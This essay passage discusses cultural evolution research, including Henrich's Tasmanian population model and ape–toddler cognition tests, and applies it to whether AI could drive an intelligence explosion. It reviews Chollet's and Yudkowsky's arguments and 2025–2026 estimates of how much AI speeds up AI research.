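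On a third, mixed view, brains did change, and the important changes made people better at learning from each other. The psychologist Michael Tomasello has long defended this position. Boyd and Richerson (1996) use two mathematical models to explain why other animals did not evolve the same ability if it is so useful. Being able to learn complicated skills helps only when others already have such skills, and the first animal born with the ability has nobody to learn them from. The ability is therefore worth having once it is common, but it has great difficulty spreading while it is rare.

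### Explorers who lacked local knowledge

Henrich and McElreath, in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe Robert Burke's expedition, which set out in 1860 to cross Australia from south to north. For the last stage of the outward journey, Burke and three companions left their base camp with five camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. They reached the northern coast after eight weeks. On the way back they ran short of food and ate their pack animals, and one man, Gray, died. The other three later tried to live on nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ground into flour. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and the explorers apparently did not know how to prepare it safely. Burke and his deputy, Wills, died, but the Yandruwandha took in King, who survived.

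Boyd and colleagues make the same point with Sir John Franklin's 1845 Arctic expedition, in which every man died in a region where Inuit had lived for centuries.

These cases are good evidence that survival in a harsh place depends on local knowledge. They are weaker evidence that nobody could work this knowledge out, because hungry men in a hurry don't show what people could learn in several years, and expeditions that coped are less famous. The comparison also cannot explain the difference between people and apes, because the explorers and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain, and a chimpanzee would not have learned to prepare nardoo from either group.

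### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call, Tomasello and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on the same 16 tasks. The children could talk but had not been to school. Physical tasks included following a hidden reward as its container moved and choosing the larger of two quantities. Social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

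| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children were far ahead of the chimpanzees on social tasks and level with them on physical tasks overall, as the mixed view predicts. But the children also did better than the apes on three physical tasks about causes, such as finding a reward from the noise it made when someone shook the cup, which fits that view less well. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. The testers were human, but the researchers found no sign that this explained the gap.

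More seriously, the tests may not be able to detect differences in general intelligence at all. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose brains are much smaller than those of apes, and found that their scores were largely similar to apes' scores. Ravens also do about as well, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If the physical tasks barely distinguish baboons from chimpanzees, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that they have equal general intelligence. The toddlers' brains also had years of growth ahead, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

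Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. No ethical experiment could test this, though the AI researcher François Chollet has appealed to reports of children raised without human culture. The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg ran the reverse experiment in 1931, when they took in a young chimpanzee, Gua, and raised her with their baby son for nine months. She kept up with him on many tests but never learned to speak, so access to human culture was not enough.

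Learning from others and learning alone may also have evolved together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared two species living in similar conditions in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. We would expect this if evolution for social learning also improves individual problem-solving, but a comparison of two species cannot rule out other causes.

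It therefore makes little sense to divide human ability into percentages from brains and culture, since Gua had human culture without a human brain, and neither is much use alone. Changes over time are easier to explain. Human brains have probably changed little in the last 50,000 years, while technology has gone from stone blades to satellites. Culture must account for nearly all of that rise, whatever first made it possible.

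### How a population could lose a skill

If skills build up because people copy each other, a group with too few people to copy might lose them. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) applies this idea to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more. At the Rocky Cape site, bone tools fell from one for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago to one for every fifteen about 4,000 years ago, and then disappeared.

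Henrich's model has N learners, each of whom tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than the person they copy, and α is the size of the typical loss. But learners guess differently about what they did not quite see, and β measures how widely their results spread. A few end up better than their teacher through a lucky guess or an experiment. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is

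change = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

The natural logarithm of N, ln N, appears because the best of many people is further above the average than the best of a few. With the bell-like curve Henrich assumes, this lead is β × ln N. The curve's longer tail on the high side also raises the average result of copying by 0.577β.

Suppose a skill is hard to copy, with α = 8 and β = 1. With 4,000 learners, ln N is about 8.29, so average skill rises by 0.87 per generation. With 1,000 learners, ln N is about 6.91 and skill falls by 0.52. The break-even point is where the change is zero:

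N = e^(α/β − 0.577) = e^7.423 ≈ 1,670

Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. An easier skill with a ratio of 7 needs only about 620 learners, so a shrinking group can lose its hardest crafts while its simple ones keep improving. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 4,000 people, of whom 800 to 1,000 were learners of any one craft after leaving out children, older people and the sex that did not practise it. Nobody has measured α and β for prehistoric bone tools, so the model shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

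Henrich argues that the cold climate doesn't explain the Tasmanians' simpler tools by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. Tierra del Fuego is colder than Tasmania, and its people also lived on seals, shellfish and birds, but they had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and exchanged ideas with groups to the north.

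### Critics of the Tasmanian model

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues reject both the model and its application. They argue that children in many small societies learn mainly from their parents, and that nobody has shown that any ancient population copied its best performer. In computer simulations, population size has no link to skill if people learn only from their parents or copy whatever is most common. Groups can also make up for losing gifted members by practising more.

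Their archaeological objection is that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. These were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, and Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building bark canoes, which is harder. Henrich's longer list, which includes fishing spears and boomerangs, covers tools that Tasmanians "likely lost, or never developed".

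Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that people commonly learn in two stages, first from their parents as children and later from someone else if that person is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for instance, learn hunting from great elephant hunters. The 2004 article had already covered such a mixture. If learners sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy their parents, skill changes more slowly but the break-even number stays the same. That result assumes that learners lose no skill on average when they copy their parents. Even if they did, a group in which half the learners copied the best person would need at most about twice as many people, because that half could maintain the skill on its own.

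The reply answers the objection about parents well. It leaves Tasmania for a separate paper, saying that little in the theory depends on one example. That may be true, but the model was built to explain Tasmania, and the objection about bone points is strong.

The loss of a weaving technique in Tonga after European contact is better documented. Henrich and colleagues describe Adrian Bell's research on women who were learning the technique, which had impressed Captain Cook's expedition, by reconstructing it from a tattered museum piece. Bell used their results to estimate α and β, and found that skill could easily decline if the teachers were not good enough.

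### Islands, foragers and students

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd reported the predicted effect of population in ten societies in Oceania in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010). Islands suit the question because the sea limits contact with outsiders. Kline and Boyd counted fishing tools at about the time of European contact and scored their complexity by the number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef scored 1, and a crab trap with a baited lever scored 16. Hawaii, with about 275,000 people, had 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula, with 1,100, had 13. The pattern was loose between these extremes, where Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people and the Trobriand Islands had 19 with about 8,000. Better fishing tools can also feed more people, so the tools may partly explain the population sizes.

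*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found a similar link in 40 societies. Population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in their total number of parts. But *Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food usually predicts toolkits better than population does. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that compared population with at least one other explanation, and only two supported the population effect. Neither of those two took account of specialisation. A large society can support full-time boatbuilders, who would build better boats even if the number of people they could copy made no difference.

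Henrich and colleagues answer that many of the negative studies used the wrong population size. N in the model is the number of people who share knowledge, so a band of 50 that regularly meets its neighbours may belong to a pool of thousands. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody can count who talked to whom in the distant past.

In a laboratory, researchers can control who learns from whom. *Bigger groups make better tools*, in Science News Explores, reports that Maxime Derex's team put 366 male students in groups of 2 to 16. The students saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game, then tried to make them over several rounds and could copy others in their group. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net, even though it earned more than the arrowhead. Michael Muthukrishna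 and colleagues ran chains of ten "generations" in which each person could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. Skill at editing an image improved with five teachers, and in a knot-tying task, people with five teachers kept more of the original skill.

Andersson and Read reanalysed Derex's data in *Group size and cultural complexity* (2014) and concluded that larger groups did worse. A later experiment with paper planes, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, also went against the theory. Flight distances increased over the generations when each person saw one earlier design, but not when they saw two or four. People who saw more designs had better planes available to copy, but may not have been able to keep them all in mind. More teachers seem to help when learners can tell who is best and can study that person closely.

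### Which human limits apply to machines?

Nobody can copy a memory from one brain to another, so an apprentice sees the master's hands and the finished arrow and has to guess the rest. When people die, whatever they have not taught is lost. Speech is also slow. In 2019 linguists estimated that speakers of 17 languages all conveyed about 39 bits of information per second. Writing eased all these limits long before computers, so the Tasmanian model fits unwritten crafts much better than it fits modern science.

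A trained AI model is a file of numbers, which a computer can copy without error. This changes Henrich's result. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program each try a variation on the best version so far, again for the skill with α = 8 and β = 1. Most variations are worse, but each round has about a 28% chance of producing at least one that is better. A human group of this size gradually loses the skill, because its best performer dies and the successors on average fall short. The digital group has no minimum size below which skill declines, because it can keep the old version until it finds a better one.

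Adding copies would still bring diminishing returns, because the lead of the best attempt over the average one grows only with the logarithm of N. Going from 1,000 copies to a million doubles that lead. Even this gain requires the copies to try different things, and identical models given the same task tend to make similar mistakes, like the voters who copied each other's answers. Someone also has to recognise the best attempt, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but hard for an economic policy.

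Digital systems can also pool what they learn in a way that people cannot. While developers train a large model, thousands of chips process different parts of the data, and the training software repeatedly combines their adjustments into one set of numbers. Every later copy of the model then has what it learned from all the data. This advantage shrinks once training ends. A model that solves a problem during one conversation usually does not retain the solution afterwards, unless it saves notes or the developer trains it further. Separately trained models are also difficult to merge, so teams of AI agents often exchange written messages, much as people do, but faster.

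Short lives and slow speech therefore limit machines much less than they limit people. But machines still have to wait for experiments. A trial that has to follow patients for two years takes two years no matter who designs it or how many copies of the designer there are.

### What the written record leaves out

A model trained on text inherits a great deal that no individual could learn in a lifetime, which is why some researchers call language models cultural technologies. It also picks up things nobody deliberately wrote down. For example, few people can state all the rules of their own grammar, but a model can learn those rules from the sentences people write using them.

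Other skills leave hardly any trace in text. In the early 1970s Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser, the TEA laser, and found that none succeeded from published articles alone. Those that succeeded had contact with people who had already built one. The builders kept some of the missing details secret and did not realise that others were important. A model that has read every article on the laser would start with the same published information as the unsuccessful laboratories. The written record has other gaps. Scientists publish fewer of their failures than their successes, and much of what the Tasmanians taught each other in songs, dances and stories was never written down.

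The training text also comes from both expert and incompetent writers. Henrich's learners look for the most skilled person to imitate, whereas a language model in its first stage of training learns to predict all of these writers. Developers then use selected examples and rewards to favour the better answers, so they, or the tests they choose, determine whom the model should imitate.

Machines could still learn unwritten skills. They can learn from video, which shows hand movements that articles leave out, and robots can practise as apprentices do. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest player of the board game Go without studying any human games. It knew the exact rules and could quickly play millions of games against itself. A robot learning to build a laser, by contrast, has to use real parts, wait for each test and sometimes replace what it breaks.

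## Does dependence on civilisation prevent an intelligence explosion?

In November 2017 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google and the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, turned the idea that human ability comes from culture into an argument about the future of AI. His essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" (its first title had "impossibility") attacks the scenario that Good described in 1965. An intelligence explosion is a fast, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability that begins once AI does the work of improving AI. Chollet's argument runs roughly as follows:

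1. Intelligence is always specific to a situation, so no system has a general intelligence that it could increase on its own.
2. What currently limits people's problem-solving is their environment, not their brains.
3. Most human intelligence lies outside brains, in tools, books, science and other people.
4. Civilisation, the system made up of all this, already improves its own intelligence, and does so at a roughly linear pace.
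5. So better artificial brains will become one more part of civilisation and will not change the pace.

Crivello's critical response to Chollet, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes Chollet's observation that billions of human brains have come and gone and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Chollet thinks that civilisation may eventually do so, but that the resulting AI will be no more able than a person to design its successor alone.

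Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the same year. He tried to show that Chollet's reasons for ruling out an explosion fail, not that one will happen.

### Coins and octopuses

Chollet cites a "no free lunch" theorem to support the claim that there is no general intelligence. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of coin flips is equally likely, a thousand heads in a row are followed by tails just as often as by another head, so no method of learning from past flips helps predict the next one.

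Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but replies that nobody lives in a world like that. In the real world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is probably biased. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised takes advantage of this. After M heads and N tails, it gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. A rule that always gives 73% does slightly better on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but it fails badly on one that lands heads 7% of the time. Laplace's rule gets close to the right answer for either coin within a couple of hundred flips. However, it cannot detect a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, which a person would soon notice. Some learners therefore predict well in a wider range of orderly environments than others, and Solomonoff's uncomputable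 ideal does so in the widest range.

Chollet also suggests that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might never learn to control eight arms, because it comes prepared for a body with hands. Yudkowsky replies that humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, and that people at a console could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot, as they learn to fly aeroplanes.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem. Chollet is still partly right, because every learner has built-in assumptions and needs some experience before it is good at anything new. But the theorem doesn't determine how much experience it needs, and needing three days would slow a machine down far less than needing thirty years.

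### Clever people and chimpanzees

Chollet argues that if brains were the limiting factor, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone else had given up on and gain exceptional power, and mostly they don't. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with this part of Chollet's essay in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), and mentions William James Sidis, a famous American child prodigy whose adult life was rather sad.

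Yudkowsky thinks the comparison covers too small a range. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, and no one is likely to be born with a complicated mental faculty that others lack. If a faculty needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten (2^10 = 1,024), so natural selection could hardly favour any of them for its part in the faculty. The differences between people are therefore a poor guide to what a very different kind of mind could do. He adds that chimpanzees also depend on their environment, and that the cleverest of them do not build rockets. An argument like Chollet's would falsely imply that humans cannot outdo chimpanzees.

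The chimpanzee comparison refutes the general principle that dependence on an environment keeps all minds at a similar level. It gives less support to the prediction of a sudden explosion, because humans outdid chimpanzees largely through culture that took tens of thousands of years to accumulate. A machine, however, could start from the written part of that culture.

Chollet also points to children who grew up without human contact and never acquired language. Yudkowsky compares them to animals raised in darkness, whose sight fails to develop. Vision evolved where there was always light, so there was no selection pressure for a visual system that could develop without it. The need for light therefore doesn't show how much of the visual system's ability comes from outside. Similarly, the children's failure to acquire language shows that human brains need culture, but not that every possible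 mind would need as much.

The weakest part of Chollet's case is his claim that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Crivello points out that AI companies complain of a shortage of good researchers and were already paying some of them more than a million dollars a year. They would hardly pay that much if additional talent made no difference.

### A board game and a chess match

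Go is Yudkowsky's main counterexample to the idea that no single system could replace the knowledge stored in a civilisation. Human players built up their understanding of the game over centuries, through recorded games and teaching. Yudkowsky says that not even the mathematician John von Neumann could have reinvented it alone and then beaten the best masters. AlphaGo Zero surpassed this accumulated human understanding after three days of playing against itself.

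The program did depend on civilisation for its chips, its electricity and the engineers who designed it. But once training started, it needed no further human input about Go. Chollet's argument requires a stronger dependence than this, in which people have to keep contributing at human speed.

It is less clear whether other fields resemble Go, because few have such exact rules or allow such easy practice. Quanta Magazine (2018) quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who was not sure that the ideas behind AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess, would "generalize readily". The philosophers Jebari and Lundborg (2019) argued in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that AlphaZero could not turn into a general agent, because a machine can acquire new beliefs by learning but cannot derive wide-ranging goals from a narrow one such as winning at chess. That seems right about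 AlphaZero, but their argument does not apply to a system that developers train on many kinds of task.

Developers have since used a similar method beyond board games. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on models that make their own attempts and learn from whether these succeed, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). This approach partly suits AI research, since an agent can change a program, run it and measure the result. It suits biology less well because experiments are slow, expensive and noisy. The lesson of Go therefore seems to extend to fields where tests are quick, cheap and reliable. These include some AI research but not all of it, as large training runs can take three months or more.

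Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game that Kasparov played in 1999 against thousands of people on the internet, who discussed each move in a forum led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky infers from Kasparov's win that a machine would not need a thousand times the processing power of a human brain to beat a thousand people, because people talk slowly and combine their efforts badly. Crivello cites a single game of Pokémon that 1.2 million people controlled jointly. They took 394 hours to finish it, while one child needs about 25.

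The chess match is weaker evidence than AlphaGo Zero. The World team chose its moves by vote, which is a poor way to combine chess skill, and a better-organised team might have done better. Kasparov had also studied the games of earlier masters all his life, so both sides drew on the same tradition. The match compared an expert with a crowd, so it provides little evidence about whether an individual can do without civilisation.

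### Is progress linear?

Chollet argues that many systems feed back on themselves without exploding. Better robots help build better robots, and large empires have more soldiers to conquer others, but in each case obstacles grow along with the system. He thinks the same is true of science, and says that physics did not advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics moves no faster now than in 1920.

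Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hold back a single machine. Barak disagrees with Chollet and thinks science has been accelerating because each advance supplies tools for the next, as when quantum physics helped engineers build computers that physicists then used for simulations.

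Part of this dispute is about units. If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, the growth is exponential in transistors and linear in doublings. Physics has no agreed unit for discoveries, so calling its progress "linear" has no definite meaning.

Even if Chollet is right about the past, his conclusion doesn't follow. Chan and colleagues cite economists who found that steady progress in computer hardware, farming and medicine has required more and more researchers. If so, the pace depends on how fast the research workforce grows. In the United States, a hundredfold increase in the number of researchers took seven decades, but AI could make the workforce grow much faster. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words) a day. On tasks of up to eight hours, models used about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the first number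 by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes AI that is as good as an expert and costs no more to run than current models.

### Self-improvement by civilisations and compilers

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a case much like Chollet's in his 2021 New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". In *Until Its Time Comes*, de Vries quotes Chiang's claim that recursive self-improvement takes place "at the level of human civilization as a whole".

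Chiang's best example is a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces very efficient programs, but has to translate it with an old one that produces slow programs. The new compiler will then run slowly itself. If it translates its own source code, the result is a faster version of itself. Translating the source code again with the faster version produces an identical program, so the improvement stops after one step.

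Chiang's compiler example shows that applying a program to itself is not enough for an explosion. But a compiler has a fixed set of optimisations that doesn't grow with use, whereas an AI system that does research might discover new ones. The example leaves open whether such a system would discover them quickly enough to keep accelerating.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg distinguish intelligence, which they define as an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems using technology and other means. Human intelligence has changed little over history, while techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. They conclude that machines would probably take a long time to overtake human techne, and that human organisations could keep control of them.

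The distinction is useful because most fears about AI concern its power to change the world. But the argument for a slow transition is doubtful. If people's techne varies widely, machines have further to go from the level of the least capable people to that of the most capable, but how long that takes depends on how fast they improve. An AI system can start using a new program within seconds of its release, while people often need months of training.

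### What Chollet said later

By 2019 Chollet had defined intelligence more precisely. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) summarises his definition as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how efficiently a system learns new skills given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. On this definition, a program that needs millions of games to master Go may be very skilled without being very intelligent. That weakens AlphaGo Zero as an example of general intelligence, though the program still used no human knowledge of the game. Chollet designed the first version of the ARC-AGI test, a set of puzzles, to measure this efficiency.

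The change also softened Chollet's view that general intelligence doesn't exist. His textbook *Deep Learning with Python* discusses what it would take to reach "human-level general intelligence". In a 2025 comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Chollet says that a system that passes the first ARC-AGI test shows "non-zero" fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

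Chollet still defended his separate claim about the pace of progress in 2019, arguing in Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet* that science advances linearly even though it consumes exponentially more resources. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that aims to build general AI and use it to speed up scientific discovery. That aim is in tension with his conclusion that better artificial brains will not change the pace of progress, but it is not a retraction.

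### How high is the ceiling?

The best surviving part of Chollet's essay is the claim that when one part of a system improves rapidly, other parts become bottlenecks. Simple arithmetic, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share s of the time in a research project cannot be sped up at all, and that the rest becomes k times faster. The total speed-up is

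1/(s + (1 − s)/k)

Imagine a project that would normally last 100 days, 20 of which go on an experiment that can't be sped up. If everything else becomes 1,000 times faster, the other 80 days shrink to about two hours. The project still takes just over 20 days, so it is only about five times faster. If the experiment took up only 2 of the original 100 days, the project would be about 48 times faster.

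| Share that cannot speed up | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A bottleneck therefore limits the speedup to 1/s, which may be low or very high. Chollet gives no estimate of s, so he cannot conclude that the pace will stay the same. Even a fivefold speedup would be a dramatic change, since it would fit twenty years of research into four.

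Yudkowsky guesses that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold, and that researchers who think 1,000 times faster might speed it up about fiftyfold. If both gains were that large, the formula would imply that computing takes up about 80% of research time and thinking about 98%, which add up to more than 100%. The guesses are consistent only if researchers change how they work, and Yudkowsky does expect faster thinkers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

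The formula leaves out such adjustments, and it treats s as fixed. AI systems that learn to do more of the work make s smaller. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out a ceiling that allows for both. The most research that can get done, relative to what the human researchers could do alone, is

(share of tasks only humans can do)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for less work on others. If extra work can't compensate at all, σ is 0 and the ceiling is again 1/s. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 if half the tasks require humans and about 370 if a tenth do. Reaching these ceilings would take unlimited computing power, so real companies would fall short of them.

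### When does each improvement pay for the next?

A high ceiling does not guarantee an explosion, because research also gets harder. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identified the returns on reinvested thinking as the main issue. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this issue for the case where AI has automated all AI research and improves only software. The supply of chips stays constant in this scenario, so the explosion would use hardware that civilisation has already built and would not require new factories or power stations.

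The analysis depends on r, the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls these outcomes "foom" and "fizzle", using the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms.

Chan and colleagues derive the condition from a standard model of economic growth. A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour and dA/dt is the rate at which A improves:

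dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A larger β means that improvements become harder to find as software gets better. A larger λ means that extra researchers help more. If λ is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace, usually because they duplicate each other's work. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E is a constant times A. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

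growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Here c is a constant. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, only if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

For example, if λ is 0.8 and β is 1, then r is 0.8 and each doubling of A takes about 15% longer than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the fourth takes nearly 7. Chan and colleagues instead use averages from three fields of AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months.

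The value of λ in that calculation looks suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Most models assume that doubling them less than doubles the pace, because researchers get in each other's way. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies rapidly increased their computing power over the same period, which probably makes software research look more productive than it was. The timing is also more sensitive to these estimates than the condition is, since halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but means the tenfold increase takes about 32 months.

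### The estimates sit close to the threshold

The underlying data come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but in two of the three fields the 90% interval included values below 1. They used the number of people publishing papers as a stand-in for research labour. They conclude that historical data are too weak to settle the question and that companies or researchers should run experiments designed to settle it.

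Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assumed that AI could replace each human researcher with 30 copies thinking at 30 times human speed. They also capped how good software can become, so r falls as software approaches the cap. Their simulations gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and have little confidence in the exact figures.

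Tadepalli thinks using a single r depends on a hidden, implausible assumption that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore uses two conditions that must both hold. AI has to become capable of doing ever more of the tasks, because otherwise progress has to wait for people to do the rest. It also has to become efficient enough that a fixed stock of chips can run ever more automated research, because otherwise the same computing power is spread over more tasks as AI's capabilities grow.

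The threshold for both conditions is again 1. Tadepalli's estimate is 3.45 for capability and only 1.07 for efficiency, and both have wide uncertainty ranges that extend well below 1. An explosion occurred in 49% of simulations. It occurred in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. On these figures, a shortage of automated labour is more likely to stop an explosion than the tasks that still need humans, and that shortage is not the obstacle Chollet had in mind.

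Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how much this matters, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. With one version of their model, they found that research labour can substitute for computing power. With another, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models, they found that each is of little use without the other. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-only explosion would be impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. More efficient software wouldn't help, because it would reduce the computing power needed for the experiments and the models by the same factor. But researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones, and nobody knows how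 much better they can get at this.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

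Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggests that AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. Some of the code may also be too unimportant for anyone to have written before. Under the bottleneck formula, if the 26% were a share of working time and AI reduced it to nothing, research would be only 1.35 times faster (1/0.74), not counting any help people get with the rest. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

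Anthropic estimated that its model Mythos had sped up overall progress by well under a factor of two. How much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress is in dispute. The guess in METR's note is about 3.5 times faster, and the guess in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is about 5. Anthropic thought it would take around ten times the gain it had observed. The Redwood Research piece treats this as roughly a fortyfold speed-up and considers it far too high. If overall speed grows as a fixed power of researchers' speed, researchers who worked ten times faster would make overall progress about 3.6, 2.7 or 1.5 times as fast under the three guesses, respectively.

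The evidence for such figures can be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 judgement about an earlier model, Opus 4.6, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Researchers can also look for acceleration in the models' abilities. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses Anthropic's analysis of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Growth in the index became either 1.86 or 4.28 times faster, depending on which model marks the start of the change. The higher figure relies on a jump between two models released two months apart, and more computing power could have caused part of either increase.

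Chan and colleagues think the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level. To check this, they want governments to require AI companies to report how they divide their spending between human researchers, automated researchers and experiments.

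## Do AI systems gain more from stronger models or from better organisation?

Researchers can make the members of an AI team more capable while keeping everything else the same, which nobody can do with a human committee. They can replace every model in the team with a stronger one and leave its procedures alone, or keep the models and change which agents communicate and what they share. In these experiments, an agent is a language model with instructions and often tools such as web search, and a team is several agents that exchange written messages. Researchers usually vary a model's strength by changing its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. If the collective view holds for AI, a well-organised team of weak models should often beat a strong model working alone.

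### Why a message cannot contain more than its source

There is a mathematical reason to expect the opposite, which Tran and Kiela (2026) apply to AI teams in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything a single agent could read while working on it, and M a message an agent writes from C. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. If the answer is equally likely to be any of four cities and C identifies which one, I(Y;C) is 2 bits. If M only narrows the choice to two cities, I(Y;M) is 1 bit.

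One can add up the information that C and M jointly carry about Y in either order:

I(Y;C,M) = I(Y;C) + I(Y;M|C) = I(Y;M) + I(Y;C|M)

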